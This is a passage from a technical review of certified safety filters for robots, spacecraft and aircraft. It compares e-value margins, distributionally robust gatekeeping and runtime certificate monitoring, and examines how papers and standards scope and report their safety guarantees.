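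The method starts from a large margin c_max that the engineer knows to be sufficient and searches a list of candidates for smaller ones. For each candidate, it tests the hypothesis that in every step the loss has a probability of at least α of exceeding that margin. The test works like a gambler betting against the hypothesis. The gambler's money, which statisticians call an e-value, starts at 1 unit. In the paper's example, with α = 0.1, it grows by 5 per cent after each step in which the loss stays within the margin and shrinks by 45 per cent after each step in which it doesn't. If the hypothesis is true, these bets are at best fair, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. When it does reach 20, the program rejects the hypothesis and certifies the margin. Reaching 20 units takes 62 steps in a row without an exceedance, and making up for one exceedance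 takes about 12 more.

An ordinary significance test fixes the number of observations in advance. Repeating it after each new observation and stopping at the first favourable result raises the error rate far above the stated 5 per cent. The limit on the gambler's winnings covers all times at once, so the program can check the evidence after every step and act as soon as it suffices, which is what "anytime-valid" means. The steps need not be independent or exchangeable, because the argument requires only that each bet be fair or unfavourable given everything that came before. The filter can therefore change its margin during the test without invalidating the test. All the candidate margins can share one error probability δ, because evidence for a margin is at least as strong for every larger one.

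However, a certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some moment during the test. In a simulation of share prices by Trakas and colleagues, one margin passed on day 725, but its risk later rose above the limit again. Relying on a certificate after the test requires a known bound on how much the risk can rise as the state, action and disturbance change. The filter uses a margin only if α plus the largest possible rise since the test is at most α₀, the risk per step that the engineer accepts. Otherwise it returns to c_max.

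It also starts new tests at regular intervals so that it has recent certificates. Each later test has to meet a stricter standard to keep the total error probability at δ. In the gambling example, the first of these repeated tests would need 76 steps without an exceedance, and the hundredth would need about 230. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of exceeding the margin stays at or below α₀ in every step.

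In the main experiment, a simulated robot drives through a maze while random displacements disturb its position. Trakas and colleagues ran each filter 200 times with α₀ = 0.30 and, for the results below, δ = 0.20. Quantile tracking, like the method Huriot and colleagues use, is adaptive and aims for an average miss rate over time.

| Filter | Mission time | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk exceeded 30% |
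|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 s | 55.7% | n/a |
| No margin | 48.7 s | 24.9% | n/a |
| Quantile tracking | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| E-values, detailed risk bounds | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| E-values, simple risk bounds | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| Fixed margin c_max | 54.4 s | 0.0% | 0% |

The e-value filter met its guarantee, but with these settings it was clearly faster than the fixed margin only when it used a tighter bound on how much the risk changes with the robot's distance to nearby obstacles. With simple bounds, it almost always fell back on c_max. Its speed and violation rate were close to those of quantile tracking, so it mainly adds the guarantee for each step.

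That guarantee is weak over a whole run. Trakas and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set, and with these settings it reaches 100 per cent five steps after the earliest possible certificate. The bound is pessimistic, since most exceedances don't take the robot out of the safe set. Still, keeping the exceedance part of the bound near 1 per cent over 1,000 steps would require an α₀ of about 0.00001. With δ = 0.05, the first certificate would then need about 300,000 steps without an exceedance.

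The guarantee also assumes that no loss exceeds c_max. The method can show that a smaller margin is enough, but it cannot detect in advance that c_max is too small. If a loss does exceed c_max, the program records it, and the engineer learns that the guarantee no longer applies.

### A budget for errors in the distribution

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, start from an estimated distribution of the disturbances, called the nominal distribution, and set a budget for how wrong it can be. The budget β means that someone could pair off the real disturbance sequences with nominal ones of equal probability so that the two members of each pair are never more than β apart. Their filter extends an earlier one called gatekeeper, which looks for the latest moment at which it can still hand control to the fallback policy. In each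 cycle it does the following:

1. List the candidate moments for the switch, for example the next 50 time steps.
2. For each candidate, draw 1,000 disturbance sequences from the nominal distribution and simulate the system, under the nominal controller until the switch and under the fallback policy afterwards.
3. Count a run as a failure if its safety margin is Lβ or less, where L limits how much the margin can change per unit of disturbance. A real sequence that would cause a collision has a nominal partner within β, whose margin is at most Lβ, so this count allows for it.
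4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the failure probability from the count. Choose the latest switch for which the bound is acceptable, or keep the previous one if none qualifies.

The confidence bound is never zero. With 50 candidates and a 10 per cent error probability for the whole cycle, it is still 0.6 per cent after 1,000 runs without a failure.

In the first test, a simulated vehicle that can't stop has to pass two obstacles. Over 25 starts, it was safe in 96 per cent of runs with the new filter and in 4 to 28 per cent with four other methods. For two of those methods, Cherenson and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the solver found no solution, so not all the unsafe runs were collisions. The test also kept the true distribution within β of the nominal one. In a separate test, raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 left the safety rate at 96 per cent and lengthened the average trip from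 7.5 to 10.1 seconds.

The other two tests are closer to practice. On a simulated racing track, with noise taken from recorded driving, a planner completed 76 per cent of half-laps safely alone and 92 per cent with the filter. For an F-16 in a narrow canyon, the filter raised the safety rate from 40 to 88 per cent. The theorem requires a fallback policy with a proven probability of staying safe, but in these tests the researchers used hand-designed policies without such a proof. For the race car, they set L from 100 recorded laps.

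Each guarantee covers a single cycle, and the error probabilities add up over repeated cycles unless the engineer keeps reducing them, which makes the filter more cautious. The data also don't determine β. Cherenson and colleagues assume it is known and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter if it isn't.

### Checking the certificate ahead of the machine

The methods above adjust the allowance for disturbances and take the barrier function as given. When that function is a large network, a verifier may run out of time before proving it valid. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore verifies only the part of the function that the machine is about to use.

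Their monitor reads the current state and computes a cone, a region that contains every state the machine could reach within a chosen lookahead time. This requires the model and the action limits but no knowledge of the controller. If the cone doesn't touch the failure set, the monitor does nothing more. If it does, the monitor finds the part of the certified region's edge, h = 0, that lies inside the cone. The network is piecewise linear, so the monitor can check the barrier condition on each flat piece of that part, as Ren and colleagues do for the whole edge. If the condition fails on any piece, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger a fallback policy.

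The machine keeps moving during each check, so the check has to look far enough ahead to cover the delay. Suppose the monitor observes the state every ε seconds and each check takes less than ε. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if each check looks h + 2ε seconds ahead, the certificate holds along the machine's path for at least h seconds after every positive result. The extra 2ε is needed because each result arrives before the next observation but has to remain valid until the next result, which can arrive up to ε seconds after that observation.

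The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to verify a network with two layers of 8 neurons but hadn't finished after two hours on one with eight layers of 16. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. However, the theorem requires every check to finish in time, which an average doesn't establish.

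With the network that the verifier couldn't settle, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the cone, though the satellite may never go there. In the 159 runs without a warning at 20 seconds, the certificate was good enough for the path the satellite took, even though it is wrong elsewhere.

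Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback policy may not act in time if the machine is already near the edge of its region. The monitor checks the network against the model, so a positive result guarantees nothing if a push that the model omits carries the machine outside the cone.

### The first surprise

Suppose two machines have run for an hour in the same light wind, and then a gust ten times as strong as anything before it hits one of them. Their data are identical until the gust, so a method that computes its margin from past data gives both the same margin. To cover the gust, the method would have to give both machines a much larger margin all the time, far more than the machine still in light wind needs. A guarantee therefore has to exclude the gust by assumption or count it among the permitted misses.

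| Method | How it treats a sudden jump |
|---|---|
| Disturbance observer | Assumes that the disturbance changes by at most r per second |
| Conformal prediction | Assumes that a jump was as likely to come earlier as now |
| Adaptive conformal filter | Allows the jump as one of its permitted misses |
| E-value margins | Assume that the loss never exceeds c_max and that the risk rises at a limited rate |
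| Distributionally robust gatekeeper | Assumes that the real distribution stays within β of the nominal one |
| Certificate monitor | Assumes that the model predicts every state the machine can reach next |

Only the adaptive conformal filter requires no assumptions about the jump, but it offers no protection in the step when the jump occurs. Huriot and colleagues advise starting with an action that is already safe, because the filter has no record of errors to work from at the start.

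A faster estimate doesn't solve the problem either. At 2 m/s, the braking robot certified for a push of 0.5 m/s² may come within 1.33 m of the wall, but it needs 2.0 m to stop if a lasting push of 1.0 m/s² starts at that point. Even if an observer measured the push instantly and exactly, the filter could not prevent the collision. To avoid it, the robot must already be at least 2.0 m away when the push begins, which is the distance a fixed budget of 1.0 m/s² requires.

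## How are the guarantees scoped and reported?

Papers on safety filters use the word "guarantee" for results that rest on very different evidence. To judge a guarantee, a reader needs to know what was proved, about which object, and for which perturbations. The claims fall into four types, and a single paper often contains more than one.

### Four types of claim

Some guarantees hold for every perturbation in a set. Wang, Wu and Singh proved that their docking certificate V falls at every step as long as no perturbation shifts a state variable by more than 0.0172. The guarantee doesn't depend on how likely the shifts are, and a single counterexample within the limit would refute it.

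Other guarantees hold with a stated probability, as in conformal prediction. The reader has to check what the probability refers to, since a 1 per cent chance of a miss per hour is a much stronger claim than 1 per cent per control step. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, manufacturers must show that an aircraft stays safe under any failure expected more than once per billion flight hours. Conformal prediction would need about a billion recordings to give a finite bound with a miss rate of one in a billion.

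A proof can also apply to an exact object that the deployed system only approximates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows this for image classifiers. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic certified that networks would classify some images the same way after any change of size up to 0.3, but in 32-bit arithmetic the same networks classified some of the changed images differently. This is surprising because such certifiers overestimate a network's sensitivity, which should leave room for rounding errors. In the paper's final experiment, the attacker also controls the network's weights, so an ordinary network may be less vulnerable. Similarly, So, Yu and Fan prove their guarantee for the exact least-effort value, but their filter uses a learned approximation.

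Finally, a claim may rest on tests alone. Oh and colleagues write that their learned barrier function "nearly recovers" the largest region that any controller could keep safe on a pendulum, a result they measured but did not prove. Their experiment also shows that changing one condition can invalidate a certificate. They added a limit on the control input to the pendulum task from Alan and colleagues. The original barrier function was not valid under that limit, so they kept it only as an informal baseline.

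### The same claim in the abstract and in the limitations

Abstracts are often less careful than the rest of the paper about the type of guarantee they claim. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that their method "guarantees safety at all time" under unknown disturbances, but two sentences later the guarantee has a probability bound and depends on smoothness assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues write that an assured filter keeps the whole system safe for all time, whatever the primary controller does, but explain a few paragraphs later that this holds for the model, from which real systems generally deviate.

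Wang, Wu and Singh write in their abstract that their certificates keep their guarantees under perturbations in the system's dynamics. But they write in their limitations that the work covers only perturbations in the states, and they leave perturbations in the dynamics to future work.

Both statements are defensible. A change in the dynamics shifts the next state, and the proof covers that change if the shift stays within the budget. For example, the model assumes that the spacecraft's mass is 12 kg, so one second of full thrust (1 newton) should change its speed by 0.083 m/s. If the real craft is 26 per cent heavier, its speed changes by only 0.066 m/s, and the difference of 0.017 m/s just fits the budget. If it is 17 per cent lighter, its speed changes by about 0.017 m/s more than predicted. The certificate therefore covers mass errors within this range if nothing else disturbs the craft.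 An engineer would find this range more useful than either general statement.

### What the theorem in SAFTER leaves out

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) train a four-legged robot to walk between obstacles to a goal, with a filter between the trained policy and the robot. An appendix headed "Guarantee scope" lists what their theorem doesn't cover.

The robot scans its surroundings with a laser in 120 directions. In each cycle the filter does the following:

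1. It treats every laser return as a fixed obstacle point and the robot as an ellipse that extends about 0.24 m beyond the body at each end and on each side.
2. It predicts a fallback manoeuvre in which the commanded speeds decay to zero.
3. It checks the ellipse against all 120 points at 20 moments, 0.2 seconds apart. It also checks that at the end of the manoeuvre the points lie outside a larger ellipse, with another 0.6 m of clearance.
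4. It combines these checks and the limits on the command into one barrier function that is never larger than the smallest of them.
5. It changes the proposed command as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition for that function.

Because only one condition remains, a formula gives the answer. A cycle took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 31 milliseconds for a version that kept the conditions separate.

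The theorem guarantees that the robot in the model never touches an obstacle point if the barrier function starts at or above zero and the filter enforces the condition continuously. The theorem includes no disturbance, so its perturbation budget is zero. It also assumes that some command always satisfies the condition.

The first omission Cinun and Hu list is that the filter checks the fallback manoeuvre only at chosen moments. This gap seems small. From the top speed of 2 m/s, the model robot travels 0.2 m before the first check and another 0.05 m before it stops. On a straight path, a point that the ellipse touches between two checks can be at most about 6 mm inside it, compared with a clearance of 240 mm.

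The update rate matters more because the filter runs ten times a second, and the robot can walk 0.2 m between updates, which is most of its clearance. The software also clips the filter's command to the speed limits as a last step, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the clipped command satisfies the barrier condition for the whole time until the next update.

The model is also reduced to the robot's position, heading and commands, and it assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded. In the model, the robot stops from 2 m/s within 0.25 m, which would take steady braking at 8 m/s², about 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity. If the real robot's legs can brake it at only 4 m/s², it needs 0.5 m. The extra 0.6 m of clearance at the end of the manoeuvre should absorb the difference, so the real robot's safety may depend more on that margin than on the theorem.

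The certificate covers only the obstacles in the current scan and assumes that they stand still. Cinun and Hu exclude hidden objects, moving obstacles that the model omits, and arbitrary laser noise. The scan can also miss thin objects such as poles, because the laser's rays are three degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 10 cm at a distance of 2 m.

The paper doesn't quantify any of these gaps, but the tests suggest that together they matter. In simulation, the robot reached the goal in 99.7 per cent of runs on the training maps. On three unfamiliar maps, with obstacles increasingly unlike those in training, the rates were 98.8, 88.6 and 61.4 per cent. The remaining runs on those three maps all ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. In 30 trials on each of two real courses, the robot succeeded 73 and 77 per cent of the time.

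The unfamiliar maps contain only fixed obstacles, which the theorem covers wherever the laser detects them. The failures must therefore come from the listed gaps or from states where the theorem's assumptions didn't hold (for instance, because no command satisfied the condition), but the success rates don't show which.

The largest improvement reported in the abstract, 61.4 percentage points, is over a method that failed in every run on the hardest map. A version of SAFTER's filter that solves an optimisation problem instead of using the formula scored 67.4 per cent on that map, six points higher than SAFTER, although that difference is within the spread between evaluations.

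### Operating conditions in aviation and road standards

Regulators use some of the same words differently. Hobbs and colleagues define verification as checking that a system meets its requirements, and model validation as evaluating how well a model represents reality. Certification determines whether a system conforms to a set of criteria for systems of its class. A neural certificate is therefore a verification result, and having one does not make a machine certified in the regulatory sense. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance, the aerospace term for safety filtering, does not replace some confidence in the controller it supervises.

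For aircraft, the main text on filters is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which is still the current edition. The standard's scope has widened, as its title covered only unmanned aircraft when Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues cited it in a paper on the reasoning behind a revision. ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex or unassured functions, including off-the-shelf functions not developed to aerospace standards.

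The practice contains requirements for determining safe boundaries and the filter's coverage. Such a boundary corresponds to the edge of the certified region, and neither can be used to predict a gust above the budget.

In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain", and lists robustness testing and performance monitoring among the ways to show this. Its guidance on machine learning distinguishes the operational domain, which describes the operating conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain, which describes those for the part that contains the trained model.

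Somebody has to convert these domains into a perturbation budget. If the operational domain of the car at the wall includes roads that slope down by up to 2 per cent, the steepest of them pulls the car forward at 0.196 m/s², which leaves almost none of the 0.2 budget for wind. Developers have little guidance on this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA provides no further guidance on how to define the domains, and proposes a method. The version published in 2026 applies the method to a neural collision-avoidance system for aircraft, where it produced a more detailed design domain than earlier attempts had.

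These concepts are also still being written into law. EASA's rulemaking builds on its guidance paper, and the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, had a three-month consultation. According to Unmanned Airspace, a second, planned for 2026, is to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, meaning hazards that occur even though no part has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. It divides driving scenarios into known and unknown ones, and into hazardous and harmless ones. The manufacturer has to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level and keep watching for new ones after the vehicles are on the road. A wind above the car's certified limit is a known hazardous scenario if the engineers thought of it. They can then exclude it from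 the operating conditions or show that it is rare, the two options that Hess and colleagues describe. If nobody thought of it, only testing and experience in the field will reveal it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes guarantees of this form for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, and a safety specification states the property the system must satisfy. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A certified safety filter is a small instance in which the world model is the plant's equation together with the perturbation budget, and the specification is to avoid the failure set.

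Every guarantee of this kind is relative to the world model. The model should include all future effects that matter for the specification and overestimate them where feasible, but it need not describe the whole world. For example, a perturbation budget can allow for stronger wind than occurs on most days. The proposal also permits a set of world models or a probability distribution over them, which helps when the right model is unknown.

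The obvious objection is that this moves the problem without solving it, because a verifier can check a system against the world model but cannot check whether that model is accurate. A docking spacecraft can be modeled with four state variables and well-known physics. Nobody has comparable equations for the effects of an AI system that writes software or advises people, and an effect missing from the model invalidates the guarantee just as an unexpected gust does.

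Learned models don't clearly fill this gap. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, argues that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, dynamics or execution can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. Verification is another bottleneck. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a proof that a neural network docks a spacecraft safely in two dimensions. It calls the result state-of-the-art but adds that it shows the limits of current methods, which handle only systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics.

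A defender can reply, as Hsu and colleagues do for safety filters, that no one should expect an unconditional guarantee. A model also doesn't have to predict the possible effects accurately if it overestimates them.

The dispute is then about whether anyone can overestimate the effects enough to be safe without forbidding nearly everything. Seo and Bajcsy's car simulation is discouraging, because a limit wrong by a factor of two made the filter far too cautious or far too lax. But their limit applied to a learned model, so they could set it only from data. Physical limits are firmer, since a thruster built for 1 newton cannot push with 10. The proposal therefore looks most promising for machines whose worst behaviour follows from physical limits, and least promising for systems that act mainly through people and software.

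### A worked report for the docking controller

The table shows what a full report on Wang, Wu and Singh's docking controller could contain, for the network they trained with a Lipschitz cap. "Published" marks items from their paper, "calculated" marks figures that follow from published ones, and "suggested" marks items an engineer would need that the paper lacks.

| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
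| Model | 12 kg craft near another in orbit, thrust up to 1 N along each axis, one-second steps | Published |
| Start states | At rest, within 1 m of the target along each axis | Published |
| Failure set | Over 2 m from the target or faster than 0.5 m/s, along either axis | Published |
| Promise | The craft reaches a 0.7 m square around the target and avoids the failure set on the way | Published |
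| Budget and norm | Each state variable shifts by at most 0.0172 per step, in metres or metres per second | Published |
| Budget in physical terms | A steady push of up to 0.2 N along each axis | Calculated |
| Spread between trainings | 0.0163 ± 0.0012 over five runs | Published |
| Verifier | Marabou, with V falling by at least 0.000001 per step and a search width below 0.0001 | Published |
| Proven arrival time | About 127 days | Calculated |
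| Beyond the bound | Under attack, all runs succeed at 0.03 and 83% at 0.05 | Published |
| Type of failure beyond the bound | Separate rates for entering the failure set and for arriving late | Suggested |
| Size of certified region | Share of the allowed states that the certificate covers | Suggested |
| Rounding | Error bounds for the verifier and for the onboard code | Suggested |
| Fallback | Brake to a stop along each axis | Suggested |

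The norm treats a 1.72 cm shift in position the same as a 1.72 cm/s change in speed. A steady push of 0.2 N changes the craft's speed by the full 1.72 cm/s in one step but moves it only 0.86 cm, so part of the position budget goes unused. Separate limits for position and speed would describe real pushes better. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), which certifies another docking controller, also combines position and speed in one norm to define when the craft has docked, and calls the weighting a convention for comparison. Its model puts no limit on thrust, so a reader comparing the two certificates needs the description of the model as much as the bound.

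The theorem limits the number of steps to arrival to (1 − c)/ε, where c is the lowest value of V and ε is the guaranteed decrease in V per step. In the search for the certified bound, Wang, Wu and Singh required V to fall by only 0.000001 per step. If c is −10, the value they assign to the goal, the limit is 11 million steps of one second each. The successful test runs all arrived within 200 steps, so this limit is extremely loose. To prove arrival within an hour, an engineer would have to require a decrease of about 0.003 per step, which would probably mean a smaller budget.

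The guarantee also ends when the craft first reaches the square, which it may enter at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis. In the space programme's proof, docking above a safe speed counted as a crash. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* proves that the craft stays within the docking tolerance after arrival. The phrase "certified docking" does not distinguish these guarantees.

Rounding error should be reported separately because the published equations subtract large, nearly equal numbers. At full thrust, they compute a displacement of 0.04 m as the difference between two terms of about 79,000. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are 0.008 apart, which is nearly half the budget. Using 64-bit arithmetic avoids the problem, so the report should state which precision was used.

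The paper has no fallback, and an engineer who used the certified network as a filter's fallback policy would still need a simpler one for states outside the certified region. Against a push of 0.2 N, the thrusters can slow the craft by about 0.066 m/s², ignoring the much smaller orbital terms. A craft moving outwards at 0.2 m/s needs 0.3 m to stop before the 2 m limit, and one moving at 0.5 m/s needs 1.9 m. No controller can hold the craft against a steady push above 1 N along one axis, equivalent to a shift in speed of 0.083 m/s per step, because it exceeds the thrust. The failure curve should therefore run from the certified bound of 0.0172 up to 0.083, but the published tests stop at 0.05.
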